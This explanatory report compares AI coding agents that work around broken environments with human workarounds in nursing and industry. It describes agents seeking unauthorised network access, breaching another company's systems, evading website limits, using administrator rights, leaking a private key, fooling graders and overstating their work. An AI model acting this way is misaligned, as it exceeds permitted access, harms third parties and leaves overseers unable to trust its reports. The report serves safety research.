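# Why AI agents cross boundaries when their environment breaks, and how far this resembles human workarounds

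## The question and the background it needs

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks over many steps by running commands, editing files and using the network. It often runs into small problems in its environment, such as a missing file, a dead link or a permission the operating system refuses. Agents often continue the task anyway, and some of the ways they find around these problems cross limits that people had set or taken for granted.

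OpenAI described one such case in a technical report of August 2026. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet to complete. The task referred to files on Google Drive, but the agent's environment had no internet access, so the task was impossible as set, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent reasoned at length about a solution, then tried to gain internet access, which nobody had granted it, through one of the few internal services it could reach. The attempt failed.

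We have only OpenAI's account of this case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the far more serious events of July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, but it does not cover the training incidents of May. The small case is still the more useful starting point because it involves only some dead links and an agent that kept going. The agent's behavior was not unusual, either. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated errors of this everyday kind and recorded unsafe conduct in about 65 percent of runs.

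Safety researchers have long known of similar behaviour in people. Nurses, pilots and plant operators also work around equipment and procedures that fail them. How closely agents' behaviour resembles these human workarounds affects whether developers can use decades of research on human work to decide what to do about agents.

### How an agent acts and learns

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and permissions. It runs the commands the model writes and returns the output, and the model then writes the next command. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. The harness can greatly change how a model behaves. After the July events, OpenAI measured how often its models compromise surrounding infrastructure during a security test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold under the ChatGPT harness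 and its standing instructions.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, which limit both the code a model can run and the effects of that code on the outside world. Sandboxes are rarely sealed, because an agent needs tools to do its work. OpenAI's typically offered a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages. Separate controls governed the network, and some tasks allowed limited browsing while others allowed none.

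In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. A grader that checks only the finished work cannot distinguish a permitted route from a forbidden one, and people sometimes find this hard too. OpenAI notes that a developer may want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from forbidden ones in training. The spreadsheet task was part of a training run, so if the attempt had succeeded and the spreadsheet had scored well, training could have made similar attempts more likely.

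### Three kinds of boundary

In this report, a boundary is any limit on what the agent may do. Some boundaries are technical barriers, which the machine enforces. For example, an operating system stops a program running under an ordinary user account from opening a file that belongs to the administrator. The network block of 8 May was also a technical barrier.

Other boundaries exist only as explicit instructions. For example, a developer may tell an agent not to change the live customer database, even though the agent's login would allow it to. This boundary holds only as long as the agent follows the instruction.

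Other boundaries are unstated norms. Suppose an agent fixing a failing test finds a colleague's password in an old configuration file. Nothing stops the agent from using it, and no instruction covers the case because nobody would have thought to write one. Most programmers would still know not to use the password.

Whether an agent can do something is therefore a separate question from whether it may, and a test by Jha and colleagues shows how hard the second can be to answer. They asked agents to summarise a file that the system would not let them open, on a machine that granted administrator rights without a password. The refusal could be a boundary, or a nuisance that any competent programmer would clear with one command. Nothing on the machine shows which, because the answer depends on why the file was closed and what its owner would have wanted.

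Much of the conduct that Jha and colleagues class as unsafe meets no technical barrier. Their catalogue includes searching through unrelated folders, gathering material about a person from other websites, and writing to third parties whom the user never mentioned. Someone has to decide what the norm is before such acts can be counted. In this study, experts reviewed the categories and the severity guidelines, and a language model then applied them to the records of the runs. Different experts might have drawn some of the lines elsewhere, which would have changed the totals. Breaches of a technical barrier leave less room for such disagreement, though the machine that enforces a limit does not record why the limit exists.

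### Incompetence, attack and hidden goals

Agents go wrong in other ways that can look much the same in a log, and these need different explanations.

Incompetence is the simplest case. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, counts errors of operation separately, such as wrong file paths, malformed commands and checks run against the wrong target. These made up 2.87 percent of the problem episodes, and agents corrected about a fifth of them unprompted, since the error message usually revealed the mistake. Agents exceeded the request more often, in 10.2 percent of episodes. In many of those, too, nothing blocked the agent, which took a question about the code as permission to rewrite it. A workaround is narrower than overreach in general because it requires an obstacle: the agent reaches the goal by going around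 a block or a prescribed procedure.

Researchers use "meltdown" in two different senses. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses it for the point at which a long-running agent lapses into loops, contradicts itself and invents the output of its tools. Jha and colleagues use "accidental meltdown" for unsafe behaviour in an over-eager attempt to recover from an error and finish the task. An agent in this second kind of meltdown may be working very capably. The agent of 8 May had correctly identified what it lacked and where it might get it, and a more capable agent might have succeeded.

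The second alternative is manipulation by an attacker. An outsider can plant instructions in a web page or a fake error message, and an agent that reads them may obey. Jha and colleagues excluded this by design. Their errors were harmless faults, and nobody was trying to mislead the agent. The distinction matters in practice because many existing defences look for hostile input, and a missing page contains none. Jha and colleagues therefore consider it unclear whether such defences help against accidental meltdowns.

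Finally, an agent might be pursuing a goal of its own. Researchers use the word scheming for a model that covertly works towards aims its developers did not give it. OpenAI's account of 8 May doesn't require that explanation, since the access would have served the spreadsheet task. But training can also leave a model aiming for a high score on a task instead of aiming to do the task itself. METR found that agents in the July events recognised that their actions were out of scope but carried on, largely to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Developers don't intend that aim, but it isn't an independent plan against them either. Some of the evidence on agents therefore comes from cases that fall between scheming and a purely helpful agent thwarted by circumstances.

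### Why "operator error" is not an explanation

Two schools of safety research supply most of the human side of the comparison. Both grew out of dissatisfaction with the habit of tracing an accident to the last person who touched the controls and stopping there.

Normal accident theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators then routinely blamed accidents on faulty machines or operator error, according to *A Career That's No Accident*, IEEE Spectrum's profile of the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow, who studied organisations and had never thought about industrial accidents, wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident and came to think that the cause lay deeper. His 1981 article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, disputes the belief that better training, equipment or design can prevent such events. Perrow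 called the industry's reforms useful but minor. His 1984 book, *Normal accidents*, extended the argument to other technologies, from marine transport to DNA research. A normal accident arises from how a system's parts interact, and the system's design makes it inevitable. On this view, an operator may have made a mistake, but did so in response to a combination of failures that nobody had foreseen, and replacing the operator would leave that combination in place.

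Resilience engineering is a younger field. Fourteen researchers held its first symposium in Sweden in 2004, and it has since expanded to cover aviation, anaesthesia, power plants and the running of large software services. It studies how people and organisations cope with surprise. Its practitioners start from the premise that accidents and ordinary good days arise from the same kind of work, in which people adjust to conflicting goals and to shortages of time and resources, usually successfully. Anyone who examines these adjustments only after a disaster will see them as errors, without having looked at the many times they kept the system running. Calling the failed adjustment "operator error" doesn't explain why people were making it in the first place.

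*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, by Woods (2025), a founder of the field, revives the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly for the world as its model represents it, but cannot detect that the actual world has changed. The spreadsheet case fits this description fairly well, because persistence is a sensible policy when every training task has a solution, and this task had none. But a mismatch between model and world may explain only part of the behavior if an agent has also registered that it is out of bounds, as METR found of agents in July.

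### Alike in what sense?

Calling an agent's conduct a workaround suggests a comparison with human workarounds. The comparison may concern outward behaviour, cause or remedy, and the two can be alike in one of these respects but not in the others.

Likeness of outward behaviour is the least demanding kind. It holds if an agent and a human worker were both blocked on a task and tried another way that crossed a limit, perhaps without anyone hearing about it. Records of what agents and people did are enough to test this. The likeness may still fail in the details. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), an essay on the July events by a specialist in software reliability, argues that the agents pursued their goals in ways a human would not. Everyone would think it unreasonable for a colleague to exploit unknown security flaws to get past the company's own defences just to finish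 a job. That seems right about most colleagues. But an office clerk faced with a dead link may hold back because they think it would be wrong or because they lack the skill, and a record of their behaviour does not show which.

Likeness of cause is a stronger claim: that similar conditions or processes produce the conduct in both humans and AI agents. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) makes part of this case by proposing an AI counterpart for each of the "dirty dozen", a standard list of twelve factors behind human error. Lack of resources becomes lack of access to the right software interface, pressure becomes a preference for speed over accuracy, and fatigue becomes a task with more context than the model can process. The list is suggestive, but no experiment supports it, and some of the counterparts are closer than others. An agent without access to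 its files lacks a resource in much the same sense as a nurse without a working scanner. "Fatigue" is a metaphor, because an overfull context and a sleepless night may both lead to a forgotten instruction, but rest would help only the human.

The remaining question is whether measures that reduce harmful workarounds among people would also reduce them among agents. A measure could work on both even if their workarounds have different causes. If someone had put the missing files in the sandbox on 8 May, neither the agent nor a clerk in its place would have had dead links to work around. Bellay and colleagues argue along these lines for what safety researchers call the system approach, which changes the worker's surroundings. They see it as a complement to the person approach, which looks for the fault in the individual and responds with training or discipline. Other measures do depend on the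 cause. The threat of dismissal works on people because they fear losing their livelihood, and there is no reason to expect it to work on agents.

Developers can also train agents to stop and report a problem by scoring thousands of attempts, whereas a hospital manager can urge staff to do so but cannot train them this way. OpenAI now says that an agent facing a broken or impossible task should ask for clarification or stop safely, and it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for doing so during training. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) warns that language-model agents are unreliable stand-ins for human behaviour and values, so a system of agents cannot simply adopt the structure of the human organisation it imitates. Practices that work on a hospital ward are therefore worth testing with agents, but cannot be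 assumed to work.

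## How people work around systems that fail them

Nurses giving out medicines run into faults much like the dead links of 8 May. A label won't scan, a battery has died, or the pharmacy hasn't yet entered the doctor's order. The patient still needs the medicine on time, so nurses often find another way to provide it. Barcode systems make these workarounds easier to study than most, because the designers specified every intended step and the equipment logs some of the deviations.

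These workarounds tend to develop in a similar order. Something blocks a person's work while they are under pressure to finish it. They judge that the rule does not fit the case and see an available alternative. If the alternative works, it is easier to use the next time.

### Barcodes at the bedside

Hospitals use barcodes to confirm the "five rights" of giving a medicine: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The nurse scans a staff badge, fetches the medicine, compares its label with the electronic record, scans the package, scans the patient's wristband, gives the medicine and documents it. If the medicine, the patient and the order do not match, the system raises an alert. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason. The nurse can also override the system when a barcode is missing or unreadable.

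Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied this process at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They used five methods because staff often keep quiet about workarounds, and any one method would have missed some. They watched and shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff and managers, sat in on meetings, and joined one hospital's formal analysis of how its medication process could fail. They also examined a month of override records from four hospitals, covering more than 300,000 medication administrations.

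The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. Seven leave out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, the nurse changes the order of the steps by recording a medicine as given before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven alter the process in ways the hospital has not authorised. For example, a nurse who needs two tablets may scan one package twice, assuming the second is identical. Some nurses mute the alarm because it might disturb patients.

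Behind these workarounds Koppel and colleagues found 31 types of cause, which they sorted into five groups.

| Source of the cause | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 12 | Medicine or patient without a readable barcode; wrong tablet size from the pharmacy; too few staff |
| Technology | 11 | Dead battery; lost wireless connection; computer cart too big for the patient's room |
| Task | 3 | Scanning slower than other methods; packaging already thrown away |
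| Physical surroundings | 3 | Medicine in a distant refrigerator; noise that drowns out alarms |
| Patient | 2 | Wristband under a sterile dressing; patient asleep or too agitated to scan |

Some causes of workarounds came from attempts to make the system work. Sometimes the label covering a medicine's barcode was a reminder to scan it. Staff who had seen batteries fail kept the equipment charging continually, which made the batteries fail sooner. Koppel and colleagues linked one workaround, giving a medicine without scanning it, to 19 of the 31 causes, so fixing one fault would still leave nurses with many other reasons to skip the scan.

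Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of the medicines they charted and for 4.2 percent of the patients. The most common reason they gave for patient overrides was a missing or unreadable wristband, which accounted for 3,631 overrides in the month. These percentages count only the cases in which the nurse went ahead without a confirming scan, so they miss the workarounds that produce one.

### An unreadable wristband

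Suppose a patient's wristband gets wet and the scanner can't read it. The nurse has the medicine in hand, other patients are waiting for theirs, and arranging a new band would take time. The nurse has looked after this patient all week and has no doubt who it is. A spare copy of the patient's barcode is taped to the medication cart. The nurse scans the copy, the system finds a match, and the patient gets the right medicine. The next day the patient has a new wristband that works, but the copy is still on the cart, and scanning it is quicker than reaching under the blankets for the wristband.

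Copies like these turned up regularly in the barcode study. Staff had attached them to doorjambs, clipboards, supply rooms and scanners, and some nurses carried them on belt rings or wore several at once like bangles.

A wristband moves with the patient, so scanning it connects the order to the person in the bed. If the nurse instead scans a paper copy on the cart, and takes one patient's tablets to the neighbouring bed by mistake, the copy still matches the tablets and no alert sounds. The system can still compare the drug, the dose and the time with the order, but it can no longer check that the right patient is receiving the tablets.

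An override would also have skipped that check, but the log would have shown the override and a reason for it. The copy leaves a record of a successful patient scan that never happened, so anyone who later used the log to judge how well the system was working would count this case as a success.

The missing check matters more when the nurse is more likely to confuse two patients. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and noted that nurses in long-term care were more likely to scan a substitute wristband or skip the identity check, because they knew their patients and the check seemed less important. They would usually have been right, but the scan exists to catch the times when a nurse is sure of a patient's identity and wrong. Knowing the patients does not help a nurse notice those mistakes.

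### Work as planned and work as done

The designers of the barcode system assumed that patients would have readable wristbands and that carts would fit through doors. Safety researchers call assumptions like these work-as-imagined. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams define the term as how we think work should be done to achieve the intended outcomes, and contrast it with work-as-done, which is what the people doing the work directly experience. They use the two terms to describe the difference without insisting that either version is right. Hollnagel points out in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done* that some difference is unavoidable, because nobody can plan or improve work without first imagining it.

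A later study, *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025), used this contrast as its method. The researchers mapped the prescribed steps for giving medicines at each of two Australian hospitals, using written policies, training sessions and advice from staff who had installed the electronic system. They then observed nurses over 91 shifts, noted where the nurses departed from those steps, and asked them about it. They needed to ask because a departure might be a workaround, a slip, or a solution so familiar that the nurse no longer saw it as a departure.

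A nurse blocked by a mismatch between plan and practice could still stop and report it, but pressure to finish makes that less likely. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) describes an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people and organisations always have to balance the resources they spend preparing an activity against those they spend doing it. They lean towards thoroughness where safety dominates and towards efficiency where output dominates, but they cannot maximise both. For the nurse with the wet wristband, confirming the patient's identity in another approved way is preparation, and it takes time away from other patients.

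The idea applies well beyond hospitals. *Principle 7. Trade-offs* notes that an airport that schedules traffic close to its capacity has little slack when something goes wrong, and that a shortage of spare parts may require workarounds. The idea's breadth is also a weakness, since almost any decision looks like a trade-off afterwards. It explains why people feel pressure to finish a task, but it doesn't predict when a particular nurse will give in to that pressure. Hollnagel also regarded the trade-off as a human trait that machines would show only if their designers built it in. Coding agents don't fit this view well, because much of their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote.

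In the studies that Debono and colleagues reviewed in 2013, one of nurses' most common motives for workarounds was to get care to patients on time. Other reasons were short staffing, heavy and fluctuating workloads, and doctors who were not available to answer a question. Nurses also felt that they were expected to cope. "Working around problems is just part of my job," one told researchers. A participant in one study gave laziness as a reason for getting around a protocol.

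### Judging the rule and choosing a route

People under pressure usually work around a rule only after judging that it is unnecessary or harmful in the case at hand. Some nurses in an emergency department went without gloves when the only ones available were the wrong size, because they thought badly fitting gloves made a needlestick injury more likely. Such a judgement may well be correct, and the person on the spot often knows things that whoever wrote the rule did not.

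It may also be wrong in a way that the person cannot easily see. In five nursing homes, the computer system for ordering medicines blocked excessive doses. Staff got around the block by entering several smaller doses that added up to the full amount, although they could have asked the pharmacist or doctor about the dose. The block was working as designed, but to busy staff it looked like the blocks caused by faults. *Bending the rules (2016)*, which draws on work in the North Sea oil and gas industry, also reports that people's opinions of the quality of their procedures were a poor guide to whether there were problems.

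*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014), which includes the nursing-home case among many others, draws on roughly 300 articles about hospitals, factories, call centres and other workplaces to describe how workarounds come about. A workaround requires an established way of working, a goal, a perceived obstacle to that goal, and the ability to imagine and carry out an alternative. The person weighs the perceived benefits, drawbacks and risks of the possible alternatives, including ethical concerns and the chance that a monitoring system will detect the workaround, and then chooses one or decides against them all. The consequences may appear immediately or in somebody else's work. For example, call-centre staff who fill required fields with invented data can give the customer a quote at once, but they leave the company with unreliable records.

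People who know a system well can find more ways around an obstacle, but those who do not know why a procedure exists are more likely to cause new problems by avoiding it. A worker who knows the system well but not the reasons for its procedures can easily defeat a safeguard without noticing. The four conditions do not require the worker to be human. Alter's list of questions that the theory might help answer includes when software could design and perform workarounds autonomously.

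The theory has not had a strong test. Alter revised it until it fit the examples in the literature, so their fit is only weak support, and many of the original accounts were too brief to confirm every step. The search also found no accounts of workarounds that people had considered and then rejected, so we know much less about how often people decide against a workaround than about how they carry one out.

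### How a forced violation becomes a habit

The psychologist James Reason studied the same conduct and called it "violations", a term he usually used for deliberate departures from safety procedures made without intending harm. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he sorts them by cause.

Routine violations save effort. Reason compares them to the tracks people wear across the grass in a park when the paved path is longer. They are common where procedures are clumsy and people are rarely punished for breaking them or rewarded for following them. Optimising violations serve a personal aim largely unrelated to the task, such as the thrill of driving fast. Bored sailors have contributed to several collisions by steering too close to another ship to show off their handling.

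Situational violations, which Reason also calls necessary violations, are caused by conditions in the workplace. After an accident, managers tend to amend the procedures to forbid the actions that contributed to it. Over the years the procedures permit fewer actions, though the work may still require the same ones, and eventually some jobs can't be finished without breaking a rule.

British Rail forbade shunters, the workers who couple wagons together, to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them into contact. But some couplings were too short to connect except at the moment of contact, when the buffers were compressed, so the only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them. In the years before 1994, shunters died every year, trapped between the buffers. The rule was sound, but shunters could not follow it and do their job with the equipment they had. Similarly,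 the agent in the spreadsheet task of 8 May had no permitted way to complete it, though far less was at stake.

Reason also describes exceptional violations, which happen in circumstances so unusual that training and procedures offer little help. Sometimes the person has been trained for the situation but has never faced it. Oil pipeline inspectors have died when one collapsed from poisonous gas in an inspection pit and a colleague, trained to stay out and radio for help, jumped in to attempt a rescue.

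A broken environment mainly produces situational violations, but it can also produce exceptional ones if the breakdown is rare or confusing enough. *Bending the rules* similarly connects situational violations with special situations that the procedures cover badly or not at all, and routine violations with poor procedures that people do not follow. Optimising violations can happen even when nothing in the environment is broken.

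The categories describe motives, however, and the motive for an action can change while the action stays the same. Reason notes that people first break a rule because the job seems impossible otherwise, then discover that the forbidden way is easier, and finally do it out of habit. The nurse's first scan of the barcode copy was a situational violation, but scanning it the next day, with a working wristband within reach, was a routine one. Fixing the original fault may therefore come too late to change the behaviour. In one factory that Alter cites, engineers introduced a temporary manual procedure because a new grinding machine had early technical problems. The operators came to depend on the procedure and later prevented the engineers from removing it, so the factory never got full use of the machine.

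Nurses also pass workarounds on to each other informally, particularly from senior to junior staff, according to a 2013 review by Debono and colleagues. A newcomer who learns a shortcut as standard practice may never make the judgement that originally justified it, and over time this can change what a whole ward regards as normal.

Punishment seems to be a weak remedy for rule violations. Reason reports a test of two models on 182 operators on a North Sea platform. The first predicted violations from the operators' expectation that they would violate, the opportunity to work another way, their confidence in their own skill, and the quality of planning. It accounted for 64 percent of the variation in violating. A model based on supervision and punishment accounted for 20 percent, and adding it to the first raised the total only to 67 percent. The 64 percent somewhat overstates how well the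 first model explains violations, because people's expectation that they will break a rule is bound to predict whether they do. Still, managers can improve the quality of planning, and Reason recommends making compliance more attractive rather than increasing the penalties for violations.

### The case for workarounds and the case against

Researchers disagree about whether breaking safety rules is dangerous disorder or a reasonable way of getting by, according to Busby and Iszatt-White's *Rationalizing violation* (2016). The disagreement stems from different ideas of what rules are for. Hale and Borys's *Working to rule, or working safely* contrasts a view of rules as fixed limits that managers impose from above with a view of rules as local and changing, made by people who are experts in their own work. Violations are misconduct to suppress on the first view but may be part of competent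 work on the second.

The best argument for workarounds is that many organisations could not function without them. British railway workers used to show this during disputes by "working to rule". Train crews took every break and rest period they were owed, and trains ended the day scattered around the country. The timetable had depended on crews regularly taking less rest than they were owed. Shortages create a similar dependence in poorer hospitals. Nurses in Malawi sometimes gave a smaller dose of an antibiotic than the doctor had prescribed, or used saline instead of the proper diluent. *An exploration of workarounds and their perceived impact on antibiotic stewardship* attributes these practices to problems in the system rather than to the staff. The nurses recognised that some of the practices had negative effects.

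Following a procedure can also be dangerous. When an explosion struck the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in 1988, everyone was supposed to gather near the top under the emergency procedure. A fireball hit that area more than an hour later, and most of those who had complied died. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down, and reached a rescue boat. Reason calls this a correct violation. He judges correctness by whether the person perceived the hazards accurately, which is a stricter standard than whether the outcome was good.

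One argument against workarounds is that they remove safeguards. Staff at a telephone switching station that served New York's airports had disabled battery power alarms after too many false warnings. When the power failed, a manageable fault escalated through further errors and grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. People may not notice the loss of a safeguard until something goes wrong, because a disabled safeguard looks the same from day to day as one that has had nothing to detect. The barcode study gives some idea of how often a safeguard has something to detect. Over one year at four hospitals, 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient, almost four for every thousand scans, apparently led staff to change what they were doing. A nurse using a copied wristband would have missed some of the warnings about patients.

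Workarounds also hide faults from the people who could repair them. A nurse who borrows a scanner from another ward solves the problem for one patient, but unless someone who can repair the broken scanner hears about it, the next nurse will find it still broken, and the fault may last for years. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of qualitative studies, still lists missing or unusable barcodes, unreliable networks and poor fit with clinical work among the obstacles to using these systems.

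In the 2025 Australian study, nurses regarded workarounds both as the mark of an expert, attentive nurse and as unsafe deviations from the rules. Some denied using or tolerating workarounds, although the researchers routinely saw them. Debono and colleagues argue that the conflict between these views causes stress and may contribute to burnout, which other research links to further workarounds and more accidents.

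There is little evidence on how many patients workarounds have helped or harmed. Koppel and colleagues listed the errors that each workaround might allow, but did not measure harm. Only a few of the 58 studies in the 2013 review measured any outcome. One found that nurses who did not check a patient's identity were more likely to make an error with an intravenous medicine. No study measured a benefit to patient safety, although several suggested benefits. More studies emphasised negative effects than positive ones, but these were mostly effects that researchers thought workarounds might have.

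The studies also differ in what they count as a workaround, and fewer than a third of those in the review defined the term at all. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that information systems researchers had also used the word for different phenomena, and they doubt some of the resulting theoretical claims. A study that counts any improvised solution will find more harmless or useful workarounds than one that counts only departures from written policy.

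Researchers have since tried to measure workarounds more systematically. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* describes how observers in four Dutch hospitals used disguised observation between 2014 and 2016 to record which medication administrations involved a workaround. Such records let researchers compare error rates with and without workarounds. Even a large difference might not mean that workarounds cause errors, because a broken scanner on a short-staffed shift can cause both.

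## What agents do when an error blocks the task

The researchers who studied nurses had to wait for scanners and wristbands to fail, but researchers who study agents can cause the failure themselves. They can give an agent an ordinary task, break one thing, and then run the same task again with everything working. They can also count the runs in which the agent stayed within bounds, whereas studies of people seldom record the workarounds that someone considered and rejected.

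### Seven ordinary errors

Jha and colleagues ran each agent in a sandbox, where software between the agent and its surroundings made the machine or the network look unreliable. One part could make the operating system return an error. Another caught requests to chosen websites and answered them with a prepared page, such as the standard "page not found" notice.

Five of the seven errors prevented the agent from getting a particular file. One file was missing from the machine, and another was missing from a website. A website blocked the download of a third because it had received too many requests. The agent's account lacked permission to open the other two. The remaining errors were a script that needed a software package nobody had installed, and a web page that loaded without the passage the user had asked about. The users' requests were short and casual, such as one for a two-sentence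 summary for a status update.

The researchers also ran each request without the error. The web tasks used copies of ten machine learning researchers' personal sites, so that a misbehaving agent would not bombard the real ones. Agents could still reach the rest of the internet.

Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-5 in one of four harnesses: Codex, Claw Code, HAL Generalist Agent, and Magentic-One, in which several agents divide the work. Smaller sets of runs used five other OpenAI models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and xAI's Grok 4.20. The researchers gave the coding harnesses full access to the files and the command line, arguing that many people run them this way. They also supplied a simulated email tool.

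The researchers derived 13 types of unsafe behaviour from the GPT-5 runs. One language model picked out anything relevant to security, privacy, safety or honesty, a second grouped the results, and experts revised the groups over three rounds. A model then labelled the runs and graded each behaviour as low, medium or high in severity. An act could count even if the agent only planned it, or tried it and failed.

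### A missing file on a website

The run with the most dramatic consequences was a trial during setup. The researchers asked an agent, GPT-5.2 in Magentic-One, to open a text file on a researcher's website. The file did not exist, and the agent received the usual error message.

The agent could have told the user this and stopped, but it wrote a program that tried many variations of the address and collected the files that describe the site's contents to search engines. It then tried search engines, one of which temporarily blocked it, and a public web archive. Next it found the researcher's account on GitHub, where programmers publish code, wrote a second program to gather every text file there, and read them all.

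One of those files contained a well-known set of questions for testing the safety of AI models, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI flagged and blocked the account the agent was using and notified the billing contact. The matter escalated to the university's administration and campus security. Jha and colleagues then dropped the website from the study.

It is hard to say at which step the agent went too far. It needed no password, and the files it collected were public. Many people who find a dead link would try the web archive, and some would look for the author's other pages, but few would download everything the author had published to find one file. The search engine's block was the only signal to stop. Otherwise, the agent broke at most an unstated norm about how much effort to spend, and how much of someone else's material to download, when looking for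 a missing file.

### How often agents crossed a line

In the main experiment, 1,244 of the 1,920 runs with an error (64.8 percent) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, and those runs averaged about two each. A later pilot of 80 runs, using Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, had about the same rate and brought the total to 1,297 of 2,000 runs.

The overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of errors tested. In 72 GPT-5 runs per error, the grader flagged four behaviours when a web page was incomplete, six when a software package was missing, 141 when a website refused access because of too many requests, and 210 when a file was protected. One reason may be that an agent can usually install a missing package or summarise what remains of an incomplete page, but an agent that can't reach the one file it needs has to look elsewhere or give up.

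The same model also behaved differently depending on the harness. HAL accounted for 111 of the 192 cases in which GPT-5 contacted third parties or prepared to, and Codex accounted for 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims.

Runs with errors were two to three times as long as matching runs without them. Because the researchers controlled whether the error occurred, this is good evidence that errors cause agents to do more. Runs with unsafe behaviour were also longer than runs in which the agent met an error and behaved safely. This comparison is weaker, because a longer run gives the agent more opportunities to do something unsafe, whatever made it long. When the web file was missing, however, Codex runs with flagged behaviour were on average far shorter than the error-free runs. The agent made a false or unsupported claim in 80 of the 120 Codex runs with that error, so its usual failing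 there was to claim too much after doing little work.

More capable models did not behave better overall. Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and also from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest:

- searching the machine
- searching the web
- reading unrelated local files
- getting round a website's limits
- switching off the check that a website is genuine

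These behaviours demand the most skill and inventiveness. The other eight showed no such steady rise, and the comparison rests on small numbers of runs with one company's models.

Making GPT-5 reason for longer did not help either. Unsafe behaviour appeared at every reasoning setting, and a few unsafe behaviours, including the use of administrator rights, generally became more common as reasoning increased. This counts against the idea that agents cross limits mainly because they act too hastily. A model that thinks for longer about how to reach a file may find more ways to reach it.

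### Searching and crossing

The 64.8 percent is more or less alarming depending on which behaviours it includes. The table groups the medium- and high-severity behaviours that the grader flagged in the 912 GPT-5 runs with errors.

| Group | Behaviours | Times flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Searching too widely | Searching the machine; searching the web; reading unrelated local files; passing on personal details found online | 341 |
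| Weakening or avoiding protections | Advising the user to weaken one; getting round a website's limits; using administrator rights; changing file permissions; skipping the check that a site is genuine | 314 |
| Outreach | Contacting third parties or preparing to | 192 |
| Access and disclosure | Trying to open protected files; revealing private content | 151 |
| Misleading reports | False or unsupported claims | 110 |

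The largest group is searching, much of it through public material. Only four of the 13 behaviours consist of acting against a technical limit on access: getting round a website's limits, using administrator rights, changing file permissions and trying to open protected files. Together they make up 191 of the 1,108 flags, about 17 percent.

Even some of these are debatable. All the cases of using administrator rights came from the two scenarios where the agent's account could not open certain files but could use those rights without a password. In one of them, the user asked for a single value from the protected file. An agent that used administrator rights to read the file and report the value could be flagged both for raising its privileges and for revealing protected content, although it had done what the user asked. An agent that instead stopped and told the user which command would open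 the file could also receive a medium-severity flag for unsafe advice, even though safety researchers otherwise want agents to stop and tell the user what went wrong.

The labelling adds more uncertainty. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) audited 2,518 agent runs. Its main grading model flagged 65 unsafe actions, but the overall frequency varied with the grading model. The models' descriptions of the unsafe actions were more consistent. Nearly all the actions were unnecessary for the task, and the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The evidence that the behaviour occurs and takes certain forms is therefore stronger than the evidence for a total such as 64.8 percent.

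Some of the crossings are not open to any of these objections. When a website refuses further requests, the visitor is expected to slow down or stop, and the agent is not offered administrator rights. The grader flagged attempts to get around such limits in 44 of the 72 GPT-5 runs with this error. The rate was 17 of 18 runs under HAL and 2 of 18 under Codex, so the behavior is common but not inevitable.

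One run with a protected file is also hard to defend. After the operating system refused access, the agent searched the machine and learned that it had administrator rights. It could have used them to open the file or asked the user first. Instead it printed all its environment settings. These still contained the command the researchers had used to create the file, which included the secret value, and the researchers' private key for paid access to OpenAI's models. The agent gave the user the right answer without opening the file, but it also exposed the key, which was unrelated to the task.

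### A locked file in the middle of real work

Short artificial tasks might provoke behaviour that agents would not show in a real project. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tried to get closer to ordinary use by starting from 100 real coding sessions from public projects. They cut each session partway through and let a newer model carry on from there. A second language model wrote the user's next messages and the computer's responses, and steered the session towards a particular situation.

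In one situation, the agent had to edit a file but found that it was read-only. Each of the three models (Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) got round the protection, or tried to, in 87 to 94 of its 100 sessions.

The agents tended to describe the refusal as something to fix or clear. Lim and Neo note that this reading is not unreasonable, because a read-only file may be a settings mistake rather than a restriction. When they added an explicit rule against editing such files, two of the three models stopped entirely, which suggests those two were not set on defeating the lock. Editing the files was nearly universal without the rule, but a separate grader gave these sessions an average of only about 1.8 out of 10 for overeagerness.

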